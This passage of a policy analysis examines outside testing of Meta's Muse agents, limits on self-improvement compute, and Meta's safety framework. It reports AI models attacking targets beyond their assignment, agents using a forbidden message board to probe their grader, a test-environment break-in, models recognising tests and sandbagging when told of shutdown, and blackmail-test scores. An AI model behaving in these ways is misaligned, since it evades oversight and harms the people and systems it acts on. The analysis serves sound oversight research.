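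Muse Wonder followed in October with a model card, a short summary of a model's uses, tests and limits. Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* mentions no outside tester in its account of the card. Meta called Wonder its "most aligned model to date" and said a full report with more safety evaluations would be available soon. Programmers could already use the model, so they had to take the claim on trust at first. Meta also planned to bring Wonder to Muse, starting with subscribers.

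The documents on Meta's models support Zuckerberg's claim about "several areas", which include hacking, covert behaviour and prompt injection. They don't show that any outsider tested the complete Muse agent, with Sentinel and the runtime cell in place, before its launch. The outside findings about the complete agent come from people such as the NebuSec researchers, who examined it after it went on sale.

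### What outsiders found at other developers

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, with the filters that normally block hacking requests switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in more than a quarter of the runs, the model attacked simulated targets outside its assignment without being asked to. An ordinary customer could hardly have discovered this, because the version on sale refuses advanced hacking requests.

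The institute reported its results on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model. OpenAI may well have known the results earlier, but the first customers started using the model without them. Even an evaluator that has good access and can speak publicly can report too late to influence anyone outside the developer.

METR investigated the Hugging Face attack after the damage had happened. It examined the behaviour and reasoning of OpenAI's agents, and found that hundreds of them had joined the attack after exchanging messages on a board they were not supposed to have. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the program grading them worked. Hugging Face could see that somebody had broken in, but could not have learned any of this from its own records.

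METR investigated a single incident and called its investigation brief. Even a longer investigation after the event would have to rely on the records that the company kept and is willing to share. If an agent did something harmful in June that nobody noticed, investigators looking into July's attack would have no reason to look for it.

Outside testers can also cause harm themselves. In the summer, Muse Spark 1.1 carried out a break-in after Irregular had left internet access open during testing. The model had seemed to pose little threat because it succeeded in only 0.5% of attempts at Irregular's hardest exercise, which requires a model to carry out a whole attack across several computers. But a real organisation with one unpatched security hole can be much easier to enter than an exercise designed to be hard. Evaluators who ask for more powerful access, such as a model without safeguards,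 therefore also need to isolate their tests better, and somebody has to check that isolation.

Anthropic responded to its own break-ins by halting external cyber evaluations. It had a good reason, but the halt showed that a developer can end every outside tester's access in one decision, and could do so just as easily for a bad reason. If the contract required the developer to announce and explain any such decision, outsiders would at least know that the checks had stopped.

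The embedded evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September are meant to be harder to send away. Anthropic has begun working with some, but how much the public can rely on them depends on who they are, how long they may stay, and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes. The general promise does not settle these details. Evaluators who cannot speak outside the company would be closer to consultants than to inspectors.

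### How many clean tests are enough

Even an evaluator with perfect access can miss a failure that is too rare to appear in a test but, across all users, still happens to someone every day.

If an agent fails with probability p on each trial, its chance of passing all n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians commonly set this chance at 5% and solve for p, which gives about 3/n. After 3,000 trials without a failure, an evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

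A failure rate of 0.1% sounds excellent for a single owner, but it means 1,800 failures a day if each of Muse's roughly 1.8 million daily users asks for one action a day comparable to those in the test. The true number might be zero, and the test can't rule out either figure. To show with the same confidence that there was no more than one failure a day on average, the evaluator would need 5.4 million clean trials, which would take almost five years at 3,000 a day.

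Irregular ran each of its ten complete attacks 20 times in April, and Muse Spark never succeeded. By the same formula, 20 failed runs of any one attack are still compatible with a success rate of nearly 14%.

Trials are also seldom independent. Suppose an evaluator runs 3,000 trials by repeating 30 scenarios 100 times each, and the agent always does the same thing in a given scenario. The evaluator then has only 30 independent results, and the upper limit rises from 0.1% to 9.5%. New scenarios provide far more evidence than repetitions, but they take more work to produce.

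Attackers increase the risk because they can choose their attacks and keep trying. In Gray Swan's April test, 6.7% of single attacks on Muse Spark succeeded. When Gray Swan tried ten different attacks on each target, at least one succeeded against 31.8% of targets, and with a hundred attacks, at least one succeeded against 66.6%. If every attack had had the same independent chance, ten would have succeeded against half of the targets and a hundred against nearly all. So some targets were much harder to attack than others, which is mildly encouraging, although a hundred attempts were still enough for two-thirds of them.

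By July the success rate of single attacks had fallen to 0.3%. At that rate, a fraudster who writes to 10,000 car sellers' agents would still get through to about 30 if the agents had no other protection. Gray Swan's figure is for the model alone, and Sentinel should stop some of those attacks. A test of the whole agent would measure how many.

### When the model recognises the test

All these calculations assume that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Apollo Research found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model it had previously examined, so Meta investigated how much this affected its own results.

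Meta used another AI model to search Muse Spark's reasoning for signs that it suspected it was being tested. It found them in 17.6% or 19.8% of cases on public tests (Meta gives both averages), and in 1% or 2% on Meta's internal tests. In one public test of cheating, Muse Spark reasoned that it was facing a classic "integrity test". Meta suggests that the training data may have included information about the public tests, or that the internal tests looked more realistic. Either explanation would be a reason for evaluators to write their own tests and keep them private, although Muse Spark also recognised Apollo's tests, which were internal too.

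Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. One public test includes questions that a model should decline to answer because information is missing. Muse Spark declined more than 80% of the time when it had said it suspected a test, and about 57% of the time when it had not. It voiced suspicion in only about one case in twelve, so the effect on its overall score was two or three percentage points.

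Meta reports that awareness of being tested affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. This offers limited reassurance because the 20 include tests in which the model showed no awareness. Of the ten that Meta compared in detail, three showed a clear difference. In two others, the model voiced suspicion in only three cases each, too few to detect any but a very large effect. Meta also acknowledges that a model can act on a suspicion without writing it down, and that the cases in which it voices suspicion may differ from the rest in other ways.

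A model that recognises a test of its abilities might hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. When Meta told Muse Spark that too much biological knowledge could lead to its restriction or shutdown, the model's scores fell by about 4% on average, and the drop was statistically significant in two of six tests. On the ordinary versions of the chemical and biological tests, it voiced suspicion in at most 2.1% of cases. Meta concluded that those results most likely reflected the model's true abilities, but acknowledged that tests of behaviour alone can't rule out a model clever enough to make its scores look natural.

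Rare failures are also harder to estimate when an agent recognises tests. If it recognises a fifth of 3,000 trials as tests and behaves perfectly in those, only the other 2,400 provide evidence of its normal conduct. The limit of 1,800 failures a day then rises to about 2,250. If it recognises all of them, a clean result provides no evidence of how it behaves when it thinks nobody is checking.

Evaluators could get around this by examining what agents have already done for real customers. At one action per user per day, Muse would produce the 5.4 million actions in three days. No evaluator could read them all, but 3,000 chosen at random, with the owners' consent, would give the same 0.1% limit as a laboratory test, with little risk that the agent had behaved differently because it was being tested. Owners who consent may use Muse differently from those who refuse, and a reviewer would still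 miss some failures. Evaluators would also need access to customers' logs, which the outside tests in Meta's April and July reports did not involve. Under the private mode that Zuckerberg wants, only owners could supply those logs.

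## Whether a limit on self-improvement compute can be measured

Meta's promise about computing capacity concerns how the company uses its chips, so no test of Muse could show whether Meta is keeping it. To check, an outsider would need to know which chips Meta counts, what it uses them for, and how large a share may go to self-improvement.

### The wording in August and September

In August, Zuckerberg wrote that people must direct the significant majority of "intelligence", but his next sentence was about dividing up compute. The September post mentions only compute. He seems to treat the two as interchangeable, but a limit on compute can be far weaker than a limit on intelligence.

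Zuckerberg wrote in September as if Meta had already committed to the division of compute, but it isn't on the list of what Meta will do at the end of the August letter. The closest item is a promise to build "sufficient compute for all people to use". PPC Land, a marketing trade site, counted eleven numbers in the letter, none of them for compute. It also pointed out that he did not define "significant majority" or a way to verify the split across companies.

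The September post, whose full text appears in ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026), did not fill these gaps. By 12 October, Meta's AI infrastructure had passed five gigawatts, according to Cheeky Pint's *Muse Wonder* (2026), a podcast interview with Zuckerberg and Wang. Meta does not appear to have published how it divides that capacity.

### Why a majority of chips may not be a majority of intelligence

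Suppose a share f of a company's chips works on self-improvement, and the AI systems running there learn to get m times as much out of each chip as the rest of the company does. For every 1 − f units of work from the other chips, self-improvement then produces fm. Its share of effective compute, meaning chips weighted by how much each one gets done, is

fm / (fm + 1 − f).

In the letter, Zuckerberg warns that a self-improving system could theoretically get "100x or more intelligence out of each gigawatt". If m is 100, a system with only 10% of the chips would have 10/10.9, or about 92%, of the effective compute. Meta could then truthfully report that 90% of its chips were serving people while most of its effective compute was being used for something else.

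Self-improvement gets most of the effective compute once m exceeds (1 − f)/f. That threshold is 9 when self-improvement gets 10% of the chips, 3 at 25%, and 1.5 at 40%, even though people would still have most of the chips in each case. After a hundredfold gain, Meta would have to hold self-improvement below 1% of its chips to keep most of the effective compute for people.

One objection is that Meta would also use the gains to serve people. If serving becomes s times as efficient, self-improvement's share becomes fm / (fm + (1 − f)s), which falls back to the original 10% when s equals m. With 10% of the chips on self-improvement and m at 100, that share stays below half as long as serving becomes more than about 11 times as efficient.

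This is a good reply, because a developer that can answer users more cheaply has a strong reason to do so. For example, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that its September model, Opus 5.5, cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, partly through better efficiency. But some gains, such as a faster way to run training experiments, won't carry over to an agent's tasks, such as selling a car.

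Efficiency gains that do carry over to serving arrive late, because a developer tests a new model before releasing it. As an illustration, if efficiency doubled every two months and 10% of the chips were on self-improvement, those chips would outweigh the other 90% once serving fell about 3.2 doublings behind, or a little over six months. A safety delay as long as the one for Muse would use up most of that time if it held back the model as well as the product. So under Zuckerberg's theory, careful testing before release shifts the balance towards the systems inside the laboratory. The waiting period that Amodei proposes has the opposite effect, because it applies only to research.

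Zuckerberg's fear in the letter is about the whole world's compute, so Meta's own split matters less. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing capacity, estimates that OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If a developer of that size put a fifth of its chips into self-improvement, those chips would be 2% to 3% of the world's total. With a hundredfold gain that nobody else shared, they would have between 67% and 76% of the world's effective compute. Even if every laboratory reserved 80% of its chips for people, one of them could therefore still produce the dominant system that the promise is meant to prevent.

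The hundredfold gain is a thought experiment, and many people doubt that anything like it is close. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises the writer Ramez Naam's argument that AI research has diminishing returns, so each increase in capability should produce a smaller speed-up than the last. But if gains stay small, the limit isn't needed for the purpose Zuckerberg gave it. The limit would matter most after a large gain, when a count of chips would be most misleading.

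### A fixed share of a growing total

Limiting the share of compute that a developer uses for self-improvement doesn't limit the amount, because its total compute can grow. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's capacity grew from the equivalent of 386,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2024 to 1.7 million in 2025. A 25% limit would therefore have let OpenAI use the equivalent of 425,000 chips for self-improvement in 2025, more than its entire capacity the year before.

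Josh You writes in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's spending on compute is growing about fourfold each year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If a developer growing at that rate cut research from 66% of its compute to 25% overnight, its research spending would return to its earlier level in less than nine months.

A limit on compute also doesn't restrict how well AI systems use it. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, METR had extensive access to Anthropic and found that in October 2026 the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, which began in late 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of it. If so, counting chips would not measure the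 main cause of the acceleration.

The evidence for this is weaker than outsiders would like. Anthropic removed a lot of data from the public version of METR's report. Critics quoted by Hyperdimensional also say that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown even faster than its models' abilities.

### What counts as serving people

Training the next model is hard to assign to either side of Zuckerberg's contrast, because the same model may later both answer Muse's customers and write Meta's research code. Nobody can say during training how much of the compute to count towards each use.

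Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, about a tenth of it on final training runs for the models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and basic research. A developer that counted only final runs as self-improvement could report that self-improvement used less than 10% of its compute, even if most of its compute went to research.

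AI agents that write research code also make self-improvement compute harder to measure. An agent might use one chip for an hour to design an experiment that then runs on a hundred chips for an hour. Self-improvement used one chip-hour if Meta counts only the agent's own computation, or 101 if it counts everything the agent started. If an engineer glanced at the plan and approved it, Meta could also say that a person had directed all of the work.

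Compute used to serve people can also contribute to self-improvement through the data it produces. When Muse helps an owner sell her car, the compute serves her. But if Meta keeps a record of the task and later trains a model on it, the same computation has also contributed to a better model. Meta could do both without breaking its promise, and serving more people would give it more training material.

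Advertising matters more for Meta than for its rivals. It brought in $59.36 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and pays for much of the company's compute, yet PPC Land found that the letter never mentions it. The systems that choose posts and advertisements for billions of people use a lot of compute. Meta could argue that these systems serve people, but advertisers pay for them, and the letter refers to people's individual goals. Outside estimates may not include this compute at all. In its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Epoch AI estimates the compute that Meta Superintelligence Labs uses for AI research and for running its models, and notes that the compute a developer uses differs from what it owns.

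A hypothetical company like Meta with 100 chips shows how much the definitions matter. It uses 45 chips to rank posts and advertisements, 15 to answer people who use its agent and assistant, and 2 to monitor for safety problems. It uses another 5 for the final training of the next model, 25 for experiments that people direct, and 8 for research that AI agents lead.

| What the company counts as self-improvement | Share of all its chips | Share after leaving out posts and advertisements |
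|---|---|---|
| Only research that AI agents lead | 8% | 15% |
| All work on developing new models | 38% | 69% |

The company could announce that 92% of its chips were not working on self-improvement, while a critic with the same data put self-improvement at 69%, and both would have done the arithmetic correctly. If the promise means that most AI compute must go directly to users, the company falls far short, because only 15 of the 55 chips in the last column serve users directly.

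Zuckerberg's own definition gives the lowest figure for self-improvement compute. He writes in the letter that any AI engaged in recursive self-improvement is "by definition directing and advancing its own goals". That excludes research directed by engineers, so Meta's self-improvement compute may be close to zero today, and the promise would barely constrain the company. Readers could easily take the promise to be much broader. ETV Bharat's English report on the post described Meta as directing most of its computing power to users instead of advancing its own internal systems. Under that description, all research would count as self-improvement.

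There is a reasonable case for defining self-improvement narrowly. *Iron Makes Iron*, written by an OpenAI employee in a personal capacity, notes that people have long used AI to improve AI, and raises the concern that rules aimed at the practice in general would hold back fields such as biomedicine. The paper does seek to prevent AI from controlling the development of its successors with little or no practical human oversight. But a limit based on that distinction would require evidence of who was in control, and chips run the same way whether or not humans are overseeing the work.

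### How laboratories divide their compute

Published estimates suggest that a majority for serving users would be a large change for some of Meta's rivals.

| Developer and period | Research, training and internal use | Serving users |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | The larger share | The smaller share |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | About 60% | About 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least 66% | At most 34%, including free use |

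The OpenAI figures come from Epoch AI, which based them on press reports. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI used a report by The Information that the company spent $4.1 billion on training. It calculated from Anthropic's profit margin that the company spent about $2.7 billion running models for customers.

The 2026 figures are better because Anthropic had to file accounts before selling shares. Tom's Hardware calculates that at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of the year went to paying customers, down from 44% a year earlier. It estimates that free use accounted for at most another 7%. The share for paying customers fell even though revenue grew fourteenfold, and Anthropic said customers had consistently wanted more compute than it had. Anthropic could have sold more, but it put most of its capacity into research and internal use.

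These are shares of spending, which may differ from shares of compute because a developer may train on its newest, most expensive chips and serve customers on older ones. The accounts also group Claude's internal work with training and research, so they don't show how much of the work AI was leading. Anthropic runs its compute as a single pool for all purposes and does not disclose how it decides the split. The measurement period also matters in a pooled system. Fewer people use an agent at night, when the developer can move the spare chips to research, so a use that takes most of the compute at noon might not take most of it over the month.

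No comparable breakdown is available for Meta. Almost everything Anthropic buys is for AI, but Meta's AI costs are hard to separate from the much larger accounts that include its advertising business.

### What logs, power, chips and staff could reveal

A developer could make its compute split checkable by logging every job. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a database that accounts for all of a company's compute in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour). Each entry would record who ran the job, on what type of chip, with which model and data, and whether it was research, monitoring, or running a model for customers or staff. One sample entry is a research job of 96,000 GPU-hours. The company would then adjust for the different speeds of its chips, separate research on capabilities from other research, and publish the totals.

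In one example, a company that isn't pacing itself uses 66% of its compute for capabilities research. When the company slows down, that share falls to 20%, and serving customers takes 51%. The other 29% goes to neither, and a developer under pressure would be tempted to move jobs into that category. For instance, an experiment on making a model follow instructions more reliably could be safety research or product development, or it could make the model a better researcher.

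Dean and Larsen don't think simple logging would be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have so much to gain from cheating. They argue that with extra measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6%. If they mean percentage points, a developer that reported using 20% of its compute for capabilities research might actually be using 26%. That is accurate enough to tell 20% from 66%, but not to confirm that a company reporting 52% for serving people had kept a promise to use more than half its compute that way.

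Auditors could check a random sample of the log instead of every entry. If they drew 300 logged GPU-hours at random and found every label correct, they could say with 95% confidence that the company had mislabelled less than about 1% of the logged total. However, they would need to be able to recognise a wrong label, and they would learn nothing about chips missing from the log, such as those a subsidiary had rented from a cloud company.

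Privacy makes some labels very hard to check. A researcher could use an ordinary customer account to have a model generate training data, and the log would record this as customer use. An auditor might discover it by reading the requests, but some business customers pay for a service that keeps no record of their requests. Dean and Larsen devote an appendix to classifying that kind of compute. The private mode that Zuckerberg wants for personal agents would extend the problem to Muse. Auditors would have to rely on indirect signs, such as whether the account belonged to a real person and used a plausible amount of compute.

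Power and building data are good for finding chips missing from the log. A data centre's electricity use sets a rough upper limit on the number of chips running inside it, so if the power implies 500,000 chips and the log covers 400,000, auditors know to ask about the rest. But auditors can learn little from electricity use about what the chips are doing. A large training run may draw power more steadily than a service with less demand at night, but much modern research consists of running models repeatedly, which looks a lot like serving customers.

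In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would later give inspectors a record of its training runs, and they would check that the training it describes could have produced the snapshots. This would make a large training run hard to hide or misdescribe, but it would do much less to identify research in which agents only run existing models. Every chip maker would also have to cooperate, and Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic alone uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD.

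Most of this research was meant for a different problem. In 2024, for example, Akash Wasil and colleagues reviewed ways to verify international agreements, concentrating on how to detect forbidden training runs and secret data centres. An inspector can detect either without knowing why the developer was using the chips. Meta's promise is about what the chips are used for, and the best evidence of that is often what people inside the company know.

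Employees can explain why a computing job was run, whatever its label in the log. An engineer might know that a project listed as product testing was really a search for better training methods. But each employee sees only part of the company, few could estimate how its compute is divided overall, and someone who speaks out may be fired. Staff testimony also tends to come late, as it did with OpenAI's promise.

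### What became of OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years. Unlike Meta's promise, this one specified an amount, a date and a recipient.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote on X that his group had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Later that month, Fortune cited largely unnamed people familiar with the team, who said that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that it had never come close to receiving 20%. Leike's public complaint broadly supports the report, but OpenAI published no accounts that could have confirmed or refuted it.

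The wording would have weakened the promise even if OpenAI had kept it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity in 2023 was equivalent to 103,000 H100 chips. If "secured" meant roughly that amount, a fifth was about 20,600 chips, or only 1.2% of OpenAI's capacity by 2025. The figure would be larger if OpenAI also meant chips it had ordered but not yet received. It was also unclear whether the team would get a fifth of those chips continuously for four years or a fixed amount of computing to use over that time.

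Meta promised a majority of its compute rather than a fixed amount, so its commitment grows with the total. But a breach would be harder to discover. OpenAI's researchers knew how many chips they had requested and received, whereas nobody at Meta is waiting to receive the share promised to "people". A Muse user can't tell whether her agent is slow because Meta has moved chips to research or because many people are online.

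### Whether any other developer has offered a limit

No other large developer appears to have promised to limit self-improvement compute. Heath (2026), in *Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto*, wrote in August that he had not heard another frontier chief executive treat self-improvement as a question of how to divide capital in this way. Neither Anthropic's waiting period nor OpenAI's proposed capability limits would limit the number of chips used for self-improvement.

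Anthropic has disclosed more than Meta, which made a promise but published no number. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed three public measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates compute. It gave a snapshot of its own figures and said that embedded evaluators from several organisations would monitor such numbers. It did not promise to change them, but expected them to shift if developers agreed to coordinate the pace of frontier development.

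In Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute proposes that every frontier developer commit at least 75% of its compute to serving businesses, researchers and the public. He believes evaluators already embedded under the White House Accord could check this without a new agency. They would first need rules for sorting the work, because his division, like Zuckerberg's, leaves out ordinary research that people direct, which is neither serving the public nor obviously self-improvement.

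If all research counts against the limit, Anthropic would have to more than double its serving share, from at most 34% to 75%. The same rule would be easier for a company with far more compute. Zuckerberg argues in the letter that any laboratory must give self-improvement a "substantial amount" of capacity or fall behind, so a developer that accepts a limit has to match its rivals' research with a smaller share of its compute. To match the $5.9 billion that Anthropic spent on research and internal use in the first half of 2026 while keeping 75% for the public, a company would need about $24 billion of compute in six months. Meta might manage that, since it expects capital spending of $130 billion to $145 billion this year, according to PPC Land, although that total covers more than AI. A smaller developer would have to give up some of its research, so the limit would be harder for most labs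 than for Meta, though Zuckerberg says that "other labs can do this as well."

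## How the pledges compare with published safety frameworks

Meta's safety framework addresses some of the same topics as Zuckerberg's pledges. It sets conditions for holding back a model, mentions outside experts, and describes what should happen when AI begins to automate AI research. Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which Meta used to assess both Muse Spark and Muse Spark 1.1, is dated 7 April 2026 and replaced a framework from February 2025. In October, Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) instead cited a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", without explaining how that framework differs from Version 2.

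### Three risks and three levels

Version 2 covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of control. For each, Meta lists catastrophic outcomes and the "threat scenarios" that could lead to them. In one biological outcome, people with little or moderate skill obtain known weapons of medium impact. In one cyber scenario, AI finds and exploits flaws in popular software that would take a team of experts a month or more to find.

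Meta defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system, and have no feasible way to regain that ability. It looks at whether testing a model before deployment and monitoring it in operation still work as controls, and doesn't try to list every harm that could follow from losing control.

Meta then assigns the model a level, based on what it could do without safeguards.

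| Level | What the model could do without safeguards | What Meta may do next |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | It could not contribute substantially to any threat scenario | Deploy it |
| High | Once deployed, it could contribute substantially to a scenario | Deploy it only after tested safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| Critical | It could contribute substantially while still in development, or uniquely enable a scenario that safeguards can't prevent in the planned deployment | Continue development only if the risk is acceptable, and deploy on the same condition as for high |

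Under Version 2, a model contributes "substantially" if it is a material factor in the outcome. The 2025 framework's test was harder to meet because a model had to "uniquely enable" a scenario. Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* objected that the model also needed every capability the scenario required, so a model that helped with a single important step would not count. Version 2 largely addresses this criticism, so more models will reach the high level.

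Meta softened the consequences at the same time. The required response at the critical level changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and at the high level from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". A critical rating could still halt a project, because Meta promises elsewhere in the framework to continue only once tested safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower. But the table of levels sets a vaguer condition, that catastrophic risks be "within acceptable levels". Meta also promises to protect critical models from theft or tampering only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable". Its promise to protect the less dangerous models at the high level has no such limit.

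### Who decides, and what outsiders must be allowed to do

Under Meta's framework, the chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the level. One clause lets either of them approve deployment, while another requires Wang's approval. Wang, who is in charge of building Meta's models, also supervises the director, so the framework gives him the final decision on whether the models are safe enough.

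Employees can report breaches anonymously, and Meta promises to protect them from retaliation. The reports go to an internal governance team, the chief AI officer and the director, so Wang would be among those receiving a report that he had approved a dangerous model.

Under its framework, Meta uses outside experts to help imagine threats, design tests and attack its models only "where appropriate" or "where relevant". The framework doesn't require an outside evaluation of any particular model, or a delay if an outsider finds a serious fault. Meta's firmest duty is to disclose, in the preparedness report it publishes in connection with a release, what access internal and external evaluators had. Apollo Research and Irregular therefore did more on Muse Spark than the framework required. This is to Meta's credit, but Meta could stop using outside evaluators without breaching its framework.

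### How Muse Spark 1.1 went from high risk to release

Meta's cybersecurity testing of Muse Spark 1.1 shows how the levels work in practice. Meta starts with simple hacking challenges, each with one target and few defences. A model stays at moderate or lower if it solves fewer than 75% of them in every category, with ten attempts at each challenge. If attempts are independent, a model needs about a 13% chance of success on each attempt to reach 75%. Muse Spark 1.1 solved 92.9% of the Cybench challenges with a single attempt at each, far above that 13%.

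Meta then provisionally treats the model as high risk and may not deploy it in that setting until it has completed harder tests. These include attacking a network of several defended computers and exploiting a serious flaw in real software. On tests of this kind, Muse Spark 1.1 succeeded in only 0.8% of attempts on ExploitGym and 0.5% on CyScenarioBench, compared with 14.8% and 26.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Meta cautiously concluded that it still could not rule out high risk.

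Meta gave the new model the same high rating in chemistry and biology as the original Muse Spark. The rating applies to two of the three outcomes Meta tracks. The new model was also better at using biological design software, with an average score of 55.2, up from 39.2.

To reduce these risks, Meta trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, added further safeguards around it and monitored for persistent misuse. The framework's example of an acceptable result on BioTIER, a test of biological requests, is a model that refuses or answers safely at least 80% of the time under normal conditions and at least 40% of the time under each typical attack. Muse Spark 1.1 refused 97.7% of the requests. In Meta's tests, GPT-5.5 refused 69.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 57.7%, both below the 80% minimum.

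The minimum under attack is much weaker, because a model that just met it would give a dangerous answer 60% of the time. Even with a refusal rate of 97.7%, someone who tried 30 different wordings of a request would have about an even chance of getting at least one dangerous answer, if each wording had an independent 2.3% chance of getting through. Refusals are not really independent, but this is still a good reason for Meta to watch for people who keep trying.

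Meta released the model after judging that the safeguards reduced the residual risk to moderate or lower in every domain. Outsiders could repeat many of the refusal tests but not reproduce the overall judgement, because Meta keeps part of its safeguards secret and the framework has no formula for turning test scores into a level of residual risk.

### The tests for loss of control

Meta rated the risk of losing control of Muse Spark 1.1 as moderate or lower. Under its framework, Meta first checks whether a model can reliably complete programming tasks that would take a professional two hours or more, or can pass simple tests of adapting its behaviour or carrying out a second task alongside its assigned one. If the model passes any of these, Meta runs harder tests, such as whether it can recognise an evaluation, change its behaviour accordingly and consistently escape detection.

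By July the model had passed two of four stealth tests, up from one in April, and its situational awareness score had risen from 29.3 to 55.1. Meta concluded that the model still lacked the necessary combination of abilities and harmful tendencies. But one of the framework's threat scenarios is that a model's behaviour in tests consistently fails to predict its behaviour in use. Apollo had raised this concern about the original Muse Spark, and more tests of the same kind can't easily resolve it.

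The framework also includes example limits for harmful tendencies. One is a score of at most 50% on Agentic Misalignment, the blackmail test. The original Muse Spark scored 47.7%, so it would have passed. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) presented the framework and the Muse Spark evaluations together on 8 April, so Meta may have known the score when it chose the limit. But it may also have chosen 50% because it is a round number, and the example limit is only one part of a wider assessment.

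Muse Spark 1.1 scored 1.1%, and SC Media's *Meta releases new AI models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* gives 0% for Muse Wonder. Meta's models have either become much better behaved or learned to do well on a public test. Either way, a limit of 50% no longer constrains them. Meta says the example limits may be revised, and it could now make this one much stricter without delaying any of its recent models.

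The model's break-in during Irregular's test exposed another gap. The framework lists the failure to contain an AI system among "emerging" risks that need more research, so an escape from a test environment doesn't by itself move a model to a higher level. But the framework also calls for evaluating models without their safeguards, which makes containment more important during tests. The U.S. Senate letter to Zuckerberg included questions about this containment, including how Meta authorises weaker safeguards during evaluations and detects unusual behaviour as it happens. Meta has promised to update a preparedness report promptly if the model is involved in a "major incident", but Meta decides which incidents count as major.

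### Muse Wonder and the promised report

Version 2 requires a preparedness report "in a timely manner" but sets no deadline. Meta therefore did not clearly breach it by releasing Muse Wonder with only a model card and a promise of a full report.

According to Clubic's *Meta dévoile Muse & Wonder, ses premiers modèles d’IA « frontier »*, Meta could not rule out that Muse Wonder Full, the more powerful version, reached the high level for chemical and biological risk. After adding safety training and classifiers (programs that screen requests or answers), Meta judged the remaining risk moderate or lower in every domain.

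The card also reports results from ExploitGym, in which a model proves it has broken into a system by retrieving a hidden "flag". Muse Wonder Full retrieved 92 flags, but Meta found that it had used the intended flaw in only 21 cases. It got the other 71 through flaws the designers had not expected. Counting only break-ins that used the intended flaw would therefore leave out most of them.

Clubic and Help Net Security both mention the high risk level only for chemical and biological risk, although three months earlier Meta could not rule out that level in cybersecurity for a weaker model. The card may treat cybersecurity separately, or Meta may have changed its assessment.

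Some other releases received lighter checks. For a version of Muse Spark that reasons for longer, Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* describes a selected part of the original tests, with safeguards carried over from the earlier model. *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a model card that a third party re-uploaded to the site Hugging Face, marks the cyber and loss-of-control ratings as "inferred". Lighter checks are reasonable if the new model is weaker or similar, since repeating every test would take a lot of work and reveal little. But a rating carried over from another model can't reveal a new fault in a product built on the new model.

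### Where a leaked photo falls

The framework covers an outcome only if it is plausible, catastrophic, new (people could not bring it about without general-purpose AI), and either immediate or impossible to remedy. An agent that exposes a child's birthday photos may do lasting harm to one family, but the harm is not catastrophic in this sense. An unauthorised purchase is not catastrophic either, and the owner can often get her money back.

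Such harms can fall outside the scope of Meta's framework even when there are many of them. The framework excludes harms that unfold gradually or that people can partly remedy, and the 180 million leaks a year in the earlier invented example would be spread over many months and many people. Meta calls the excluded harms serious and leaves them to other safety processes.

Fraud is a partial exception. One of the cyber outcomes is large financial loss from automated scams, which covers criminals who use Meta's model to deceive many people. It is less clear whether it covers a fraudster who deceives many Muse agents into paying him. The total loss could be the same, but the model would be acting for the victims rather than the criminal.

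Meta's framework also promises tests for prompt injection in common uses of agents and several layers of defence. But it sets no success rate for these attacks that would raise a model's risk level or block its release. A model could follow planted instructions far more often than its rivals and still be rated moderate or lower.

The framework is also ambiguous about whether launching Muse required a new report. New tools or agent software require one if they materially increase a model's capabilities in the three catastrophic domains. Giving Muse a mailbox and a bank card does little to help it design a weapon, so on this reading Meta needed no report. However, Meta also promises to update a report when changed circumstances materially alter its risk assessment. Its example is a model deployed with more "affordances", or ways to act, which would cover Muse. Under either clause, the report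 would mainly concern catastrophic risks.

### The rules for everyday harms

Several other documents deal with parts of the problem, but none sets a published condition for launching a personal agent.

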